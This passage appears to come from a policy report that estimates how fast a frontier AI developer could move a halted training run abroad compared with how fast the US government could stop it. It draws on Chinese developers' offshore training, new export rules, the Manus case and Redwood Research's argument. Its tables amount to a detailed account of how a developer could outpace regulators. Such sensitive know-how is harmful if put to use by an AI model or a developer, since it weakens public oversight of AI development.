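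According to The National Law Review (2026), linked data centers that share a job count as one site, and access through an intermediary also counts. Whoever holds the chips must comply, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license. VOA reports that the deadline is 17 February 2027 and that BIS will decide case by case. The deadline comes 40 months after BIS asked for comments.

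In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter three days after the release of Fable 5. The response in the Malaysian case was much slower, mainly because the department could not act as directly against the companies involved. Anthropic was an American company to which it could address a letter. In the Malaysian case, the user was Chinese, the data center operator was Malaysian, and the only American company involved no longer had the chips. To restrict the data center operators, BIS had to claim a power it had previously said it did not have. An American developer that continued its work offshore would be in Anthropic's position. If a foreign partner took over the work, the US government would be closer to its position in the Malaysian case, though it would now have a precedent for controlling how foreign data centers use American chips.

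### The first effects on Chinese developers

The rule began to have an effect well before the February deadline. In the week BIS released it, bankers were reassessing plans to finance Nvidia chips that the Singapore company Aolani Cloud wanted to buy to serve ByteDance, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. By 26 November, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, four of the five countries for which the rule added chip licenses.

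Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The Business Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributes this partly to American developers' safeguards against distillation, which were working before the rule existed, so the delay is weaker evidence of the rule's effect. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, the company released GLM-5.4, which reuses an older base model.

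Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. In its internal worst-case estimates, losing all foreign access would lengthen the interval to 12 months or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027. A person who knows its operations said computing available in China could not make up the shortfall. BIS may still license some of the leases.

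Moonshot has stepped up its search for capacity in Europe, where it has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 Blackwell chips. But the rule applies worldwide, and each cluster would be about 27 times the limit. A European provider would need a license, as a Malaysian one does. Industry insiders say other Chinese companies are looking for ways around the rule, but that these workarounds are risky and large enough clusters are hard to find.

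Developers that stayed in China are less affected by the rule, though they are also short of chips. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, and since mid-November it has limited the length of documents its chatbot can process. People familiar with the matter said it was moving computing power from customers to training, which seems to have needed no one's permission.

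### Manus and Beijing's response

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and data analysis, and it relies largely on models that other companies trained. Its Chinese founders launched the agent in March 2025. By July they had moved the headquarters and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore, and they laid off most of the employees who remained in China. The publicly visible part of the move therefore took about four months, for a company with just over a hundred people and no training cluster.

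Beijing raised no public objection when Manus moved abroad. At the end of December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion, and said that no Chinese owners would remain. About ten days later, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on technology exports and foreign investment. In March 2026, news reports said that officials had called two of Manus's founders to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. In late April, China's economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

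The move succeeded, and the Chinese government did not respond until Meta bought Manus more than five months later. It could still act because the founders were Chinese citizens and had returned to China when officials asked them to. Undoing the sale was harder because Manus staff had already worked for Meta in Singapore for months, and returning the shares would not remove the knowledge Meta had gained.

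### Limits on travel by Chinese AI staff

China had started to control the movement of AI staff before the Manus case. Early in 2025, according to press reports, officials advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, because they worried that travelers might reveal confidential information or that the US might have an executive detained and use the case in negotiations. In March 2025, DeepSeek's parent company was reportedly holding some employees' passports. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese government does not appear to have published a general rule.

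Chinese law already lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if their departure could harm national security. The United States can't do this as easily. The State Department can revoke a passport on national security grounds, a power the Supreme Court upheld in 1981, but it has to act against one person at a time and defend each decision. An American researcher who also holds another country's passport might be able to leave anyway.

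The travel limits did not stop the training in Malaysia. The four engineers left Beijing the same month the reports about DeepSeek came out. Chinese officials seem to have been trying to keep certain people and their knowledge at home, and they had no reason to stop a company from using better chips abroad.

### What would be different for an American developer

China's government supported the developers throughout. When journalists asked about the Malaysian case, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China required its companies to obey local laws and opposed coercing other countries into restricting cooperation with China. China's commerce ministry later called the November rule an abuse of export controls. By contrast, a US developer that defied a halt order would face opposition from its own government from the first day, and that government has power over its bank accounts and executives.

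The Chinese leases were also legal at the time. One data center operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that the arrangement was "all legally compliant". Landlords, banks and chip sellers could deal with Alibaba without much risk, but they became cautious within days of the law changing. They would probably be at least as cautious with a developer that the US government had ordered to stop, particularly if they needed American chips themselves.

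The runs were also much smaller. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining Z.ai's GLM-5 took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which 2,400 H100s could have done in about 82 days. A run the size of Grok 4 would take the same cluster more than 16 years. A Chinese developer can therefore move a competitive run to a single rented hall, while an American developer would need a site about forty times as large to finish a half-completed run of Grok 4's size in three months.

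Finally, the Chinese companies went abroad to get better chips than they could buy at home. An American developer would be leaving the country that has most of the world's AI computing and looking for space in much smaller markets. If BIS refuses most of the licenses, Chinese tenants will have to give up their larger leases by 17 February, which may make some of that space easier to rent.

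## Relocation time against government response time

The US government could act against an American developer by letter within days instead of spending three years on a new rule, so the outcome depends on how quickly the developer can move. A developer that already trains models abroad could probably resume training there before the government reacted. A developer that had to rent new computing capacity would probably be too late, and leaving the US entirely would take long enough for even a slow government to intervene.

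### Relocation time in four cases

The table combines the estimates from earlier sections, in days, and the totals are this report's own calculations. In the RL case, the developer has finished pretraining and continues with reinforcement learning at a foreign site where it already trains. In the two pretraining cases, it resumes an interrupted run, either on foreign chips it has so far used to serve customers or on chips it still has to rent.

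| Step | RL at a prepared site | Pretraining on its own chips abroad | Pretraining on newly rented chips | Full exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the files | Under 1 | 1–7 | 1–7 | 1–7 |
| Getting chips | 2–7 | 7–21 | 90–120 | 90–480 |
| Bring-up | 0–7 | 7–49 | 14–60 | 14–60 |
| Moving people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30–180 |
| Moving the legal seat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180–540 |
| Total | 2–14 | 14–70 | 104–180 | 180–540 |
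| What sets the total | Chips and bring-up | Mostly bring-up | Getting chips | Legal seat |

Each total is the longest chain of steps, with bring-up added to the time for getting chips.

A company moving its training to rented chips would spend most of the time waiting for a provider to deliver them. If the provider could deliver in half the time, the move would take 59 to 120 days. In a full exit, faster delivery would not help unless the company could also move its legal seat faster. At the high end, building a new data center and starting training in it would take as long as the legal move, about 18 months. That assumes the company could still buy advanced chips. If the United States cut off its supply, there would be no upper limit on how long the move could take.

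### Response time

The government's side of the comparison has three parts:

response time = detection + decision + compliance

Detection lasts from the start of the move until an official who can act knows about it. An employee or a cloud provider might tell the government on the first day. The slow value of 38 days is how long news of OpenAI's Medicare breach took to travel from the company's records to the Australian prime minister's office. A developer that hid its move could stay undetected for longer.

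The decision took three days in the June 2026 case, ten days when President Carter froze Iranian assets, and 79 days for Nvidia's H20 chip, counting from the release of DeepSeek's R1. These figures include some of the time officials took to notice the problem, so adding them to the detection time slightly overstates the total.

Compliance can take only hours. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), published about seven hours after the June letter reached Anthropic, reported that the company had already shut off both models. The next table rounds the seven hours up to a day.

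| Part of the response, in days | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 14 | 38 |
| Decision | 3 | 10 | 79 |
| Compliance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 25 | 118 |

The middle value for detection is a guess. The middle column describes a government that is paying attention but has made no special preparations.

Preparing can shorten the decision more than any other part of a government's response. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that the United States has no single comprehensive federal law on AI, so officials would have to work out which power to use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off directives to use. One official can sign such a directive quickly, but agencies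 can also argue over it for months. If a halt order already named the company and barred it from continuing abroad, officials would have little left to decide, and the response would take 2, 15 or 39 days.

### Who finishes first

A developer gains much less from restarting a run abroad than from finishing it. On 100,000 H100-equivalents, the second half of a run the size of the outside estimate for Mythos takes 94 days, and the last tenth takes 19. The table adds these training times to the relocation times.

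| Case | Days until training resumes | Days until a half-completed run is finished | Days until a 90% complete run is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL at a prepared site | 2–14 | 96–108 | 21–33 |
| Pretraining on its own chips abroad | 14–70 | 108–164 | 33–89 |
| Pretraining on newly rented chips | 104–180 | 198–274 | 123–199 |
| Full exit | 180–540 | 274–634 | 199–559 |

With a prepared site, the developer would resume training before a government with a 25-day response could stop it. The government would still interrupt a half-completed run, which would have more than two months of work left. It would be much less likely to stop the run if it issued the order when the model was nearly done, since the developer could finish in 21 to 33 days. A government that took 118 days to respond would be too late to stop either run.

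A developer using its own chips abroad could resume training before or after the 25-day government response, depending mostly on how long bring-up takes. With newly rented chips, it would almost always resume after the 25-day response, and would get at most two weeks of training before the slow response. A full exit would take at least two months longer than the slow response. In that case, the government needs to act before the company has left, because afterwards the government would depend on the host country.

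These results assume that the company obeys once an order reaches it. No frontier developer has refused one, so there is no evidence on how long it would take to force compliance by freezing accounts or prosecuting executives.

If the developer already pretrains at the scale it needs at a site abroad, it could resume a pretraining run there in 7 to 28 days, instead of the 104 to 180 days it needs with rented chips. That saves 97 to 152 days, several times the government's middle response time. If the government has also prepared, by settling in advance what the order covers abroad, the RL case becomes nearly even. The developer would need 2 to 14 days and the government 15, almost all of them for detection.

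### The same move in 2028

With larger foreign sites, a developer could have enough chips of its own abroad to avoid the rental market, and it could finish the run sooner. In the earlier construction scenarios, a site in the Gulf has 1.5 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028 if building goes fast, and 0.17 to 0.25 million if it goes slowly. A whole frontier run at that point would need 1.3 to 2.2 million for about three months. The calculation below assumes that the developer is the site's main tenant and can take all the chips away from customers.

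| Half-completed pretraining run | Days to resume | Days to finish the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, newly rented chips | 104–180 | 94 | 198–274 |
| 2028, fast-built site | 14–70 | 28–69 | 42–139 |
| 2028, slow-built site | 14–70 | 244–608 | 258–678 |

A government that responded in 25 days would still stop the run in all three rows. One that took 118 days would stop the 2026 run but might be too late for the run at the fast-built site. The 14 to 70 days are optimistic for such a large cluster, because Meta's training was interrupted every 18 minutes on a cluster at most a tenth of the size, and nobody has published an account of a run on a million chips.

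The fast scenario depends on the Gulf projects going roughly as announced. Just Security wrote in 2025 that the deals from President Trump's Gulf tour, taken at face value, would be far larger than most other AI projects worldwide. It also reported that critics feared the deals would move American AI infrastructure to authoritarian states whose interests only partly match those of the United States. For any single site in the UAE, the slow scenario still looks more likely.

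### Whether a company could leave the United States

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 post from a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that a full exit would fail. It considers a company that wants to escape the US government's control and therefore has to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. The argument has five premises:

1. The government would notice the move.
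2. The president could block the exports and payments without Congress.
3. The company could not get its assets out against the government's will.
4. It could not compete without them.
5. Officials and the public would want to stop it.

A government would very likely notice a full exit. Redwood Research points out that hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate, and compares the news to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The Chinese start-up Manus is a partial counterexample, since Beijing raised no public objection for months after the company moved to Singapore. But Manus was small, and a frontier developer would get far more attention.

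The June 2026 letter supports the claim about presidential power. Although export controls had not previously covered Anthropic's models, the order took effect in an evening. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls it the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Chips are legally simpler because export rules already cover them. To block payments, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Redwood Research considers the Supreme Court's ruling against the IEEPA tariffs a poor guide here, since tariffs are taxes and a ban on transactions is a restriction. That seems right, because presidents have normally used the act to block transactions. Redwood Research adds that stopping a company from leaving would be easier than nationalizing it. The president cannot seize private property without Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that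 would have allowed it have expired.

Since November 2026, export rules have clearly not covered AI weights sent to most destinations, unless the government sends the company a letter before the transfer. Redwood Research's post therefore goes too far in saying that moving the intellectual property would be illegal. A reader of the post objected that no export rule seemed to cover weights.

The claim that the assets could not leave is therefore much stronger for chips than for weights. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, according to Redwood Research, while a frontier company would need to move millions. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally, but that took many groups several years. A frontier company's chips also sit in a few large data centers, where officials can watch them. Banks, shippers and cloud providers would face penalties for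 helping, so the company would have to do nearly everything alone.

Staff would be harder to stop from leaving. Redwood Research concedes that individuals could probably leave with their own money. One reader of its post cited Mistral, a French developer founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, which hires from American companies without objection from Washington. The author replied that staff who left without the chips, money and intellectual property would lose their lead, and that a mass departure would provoke a stronger reaction than a gradual one.

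### Whether it could compete abroad

The gap in computing capacity between the United States and Europe supports the premise that the company would fall behind. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* examines the idea of moving Anthropic to Europe after its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a single American project, while all the public European supercomputers together had roughly 57,000 AI chips. The EU's planned "gigafactories" would not operate before 2028.

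The other obstacle is money. Leicht thought Anthropic would not give up the chance to be the first large AI company to list in New York for a later and weaker listing in London. That reason no longer applies, since Anthropic listed in November, but a listed company has many more American shareholders to persuade. Redwood Research also expects almost every large international bank to refuse the company's business, because these banks need access to the United States. Paying salaries could then become difficult.

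One reader suggested that the company could move to Europe and keep using American data centers. Leicht doubts it, because the government could restrict a foreign company's remote access to American chips. The November rule on Chinese customers makes such a restriction more plausible, though that rule covers data centers abroad. Another reader argued that over two years or more, where companies install new chips matters far more than where today's chips are. Redwood Research answers that the US government could cut off the supply of new chips by threatening manufacturers' access to American equipment and software. This threat works only while manufacturers need American technology, and Richardson and colleagues warn that other countries may gradually find substitutes.

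A halt order also weakens this premise in a way Redwood Research does not consider. A company that left would fall behind because its American rivals could keep training on better clusters. If the order stopped those rivals too, a company that took a tenth of its chips abroad might be the most advanced developer still training outside China. Staying would set it back more than in an ordinary dispute with the government, so it might accept losses from moving that would otherwise keep it at home.

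### Whether the government would want to stop it

Redwood Research sees evidence of political will in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which treats American dominance in AI as a national security imperative, and in bipartisan support in Congress for limits on chip sales. It expects the United States to act even if the company chose an allied country. The United States has already pressed foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts and allies to enforce chip controls against China, and it has used secondary sanctions to make Europeans comply with its Iran policy.

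A reader objected that the same government was letting Nvidia sell chips to China and letting companies build data centers in the Middle East. The author accepted this as weak evidence of a more permissive attitude, but argued that chip sales bring profits and taxes to the United States and can be restricted later, whereas the government would struggle to bring back a company that had left. This argument is persuasive for a full exit. It would not give officials the same reason to object to an American company training at its own site in Abu Dhabi, which also earns profits for the United States.

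Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, reports that in September 2026 President Trump was resisting calls to slow AI development and attacking Anthropic. That makes a federal halt order less likely, but it is little evidence of whether he would let a company leave. A president who had ordered a halt would presumably want to enforce it. But if the order came from a state court, for instance in the case that Florida's attorney general has brought against OpenAI, a federal government that disliked the order might do nothing to help enforce it. The company might then only need to move to another state, if the order had no force there.

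### Why offshore continuation is different

Even if Redwood Research's argument is entirely correct, an offshore continuation could still be a problem for a government. The company would copy files to a cluster it already rents or owns, moving few or no staff and leaving its chips and legal seat where they are. Journalists would have little to notice, customs officers would have nothing to stop, and banks might have no new payment to block. The argument's premises about assets and competitiveness would not apply, because the company would keep its American business and use the foreign site only for the forbidden run.

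A common view, shared by Redwood Research, is that the US government could still enforce its restrictions on a company that relocated but relied on American cloud providers. Richardson and colleagues think authority over American data center operators may be the second most far-reaching tool the United States has over AI development abroad, after chip controls. But they also found large investments in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa that, as far as they know, fall outside this authority. In those cases, the US government might have to rely on agreements with other governments.

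The reply shows that the government could punish the company and eventually stop the run, but not that it would do so before the developer had trained the model. Fines and prosecutions might still deter executives, particularly those with large personal fortunes in the United States. They would deter them less if the executives expected the finished model to be so valuable that the government would rather use it than punish them.

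### Threats to leave

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists regulatory arbitrage, in which companies relocate to avoid stricter rules, among the reasons AI is hard for one country to govern alone. Companies have raised the possibility of relocating when they wanted to influence a decision.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the company might withdraw ChatGPT from the European Union because of the EU's planned AI rules. By Friday of the same week he said it had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Withdrawing a product from a market is much easier than moving a company.

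In 2025 OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's conversion to a for-profit structure, The Decoder reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. A $19 billion funding deal depended on that conversion. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. In October the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved a version that left OpenAI's nonprofit arm nominally in control, with a stake of about 26% worth $130 billion. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), experts said the for-profit company could still end up making the decisions. OpenAI stayed, and outsiders cannot tell whether the talk of leaving affected the terms.

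Companies also threaten more generally to relocate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with little oversight. OpenAI told the British government that companies choose where to train partly by how easy it is to comply with the rules. Abiri replies that China, the usual alternative in this argument, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and that its required security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Abiri also cites research that blames Europe's lag in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, bankruptcy law and immigration rules. This is decent evidence that ordinary regulation rarely drives companies away. A halt order would burden a developer far more than an assessment or routine paperwork, so the evidence is a weaker guide to how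 it would react to one.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the June order, objected to the decision but supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. In October, Anthropic told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*.

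Redwood Research and Leicht both conclude that threatening to leave the United States gives a frontier company no real leverage, because the government knows the company can't leave. Leicht adds that a public invitation from Europe would hurt Anthropic, which would have to reject it loudly or risk the administration calling the company disloyal and retaliating.

A threat to build the next data center abroad is more believable, since companies are already doing so. Leicht wants a sizeable minority of American developers' computing to be in allied democracies, to protect developers and allies from an overbearing US government. He would let Washington limit what technology moves there. If a developer had used these data centers for training before a halt order, it could continue training abroad months sooner. A government that makes concessions to keep a company's headquarters could therefore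 still lose much of its ability to enforce a halt, unless it also considers where the company trains.
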